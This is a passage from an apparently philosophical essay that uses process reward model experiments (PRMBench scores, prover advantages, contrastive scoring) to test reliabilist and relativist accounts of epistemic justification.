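| Contrastive score | 34.6 | 58.8 | 0.16 |
| Merged | 36.8 | 60.7 | 0.30 |

PRMBench also tests how well a model judges individual steps. Labelling times are relative to ordinary rollouts. Adding the prover's advantages made the reward model much better at finding errors, although Setlur and colleagues had not designed them for that. Part of the improvement may come from consulting a second model, regardless of how its answers are used. The contrastive score did even better on PRMBench and took a fraction of the labelling time.

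Lee and colleagues used only one prover, with 1.5 billion parameters, and didn't train any policy with the scores, so their results don't show how to choose a prover or whether advantages improve reinforcement learning. The contrastive score still depends on the choice of policy. It replaces a completer's success rate with one model's probabilities for the answers, and another model might give the same step a different score.

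### Whether usefulness settles justification

The Gemma experiments fit rather well with the view that purposes select types. Which prover worked best for a given use was a matter of fact, and people could easily have guessed wrong, for example by expecting the strongest model to work best. This is the kind of objectivity that *Reliabilism and Relativism* requires.

But that proposal also requires the purpose to select a type that includes the believer's own process, which is how it deals with the birdsong. A separate prover doesn't meet this condition. The policy that wrote the step does, but its own advantages add nothing to the average training update. Setlur and colleagues therefore had reason to replace the completer best suited to represent the writer's reliability.

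A useful reward can also favour a false step, and they accept this when they allow that incorrect steps may help a policy explore. This is reasonable for training, but as an account of justification it faces the objection about the scientist and the grant, because it credits a claim with the true answers that come later. The claim about 17 is false whichever policy does the sampling and whatever a policy might learn from writing it.

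A relativist could answer that evaluating a belief is itself a purpose, distinct from training. *Reliabilism and Relativism* uses this purpose in its main example, where Ravonda looks through a window and comes to believe that a postal worker is at her door. People evaluating her belief should classify the process that produced it as seeing in normal conditions, even if they wrongly think that conditions were abnormal. But "seeing in normal conditions" and "seeing something shaped like a postal worker" both describe what she did. We can't decide which description serves the purpose of evaluating justification unless we already know what her justification depends on, which the relevant type was supposed to explain.

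Choosing the sampling policy for its usefulness therefore replaces the question about justification with one about training, which experiments can answer. Someone choosing a reward for Maya's subtraction can try several provers and keep the one that produces the best policy. The result would not show whether the model had good grounds for writing that the change was 6 dollars.
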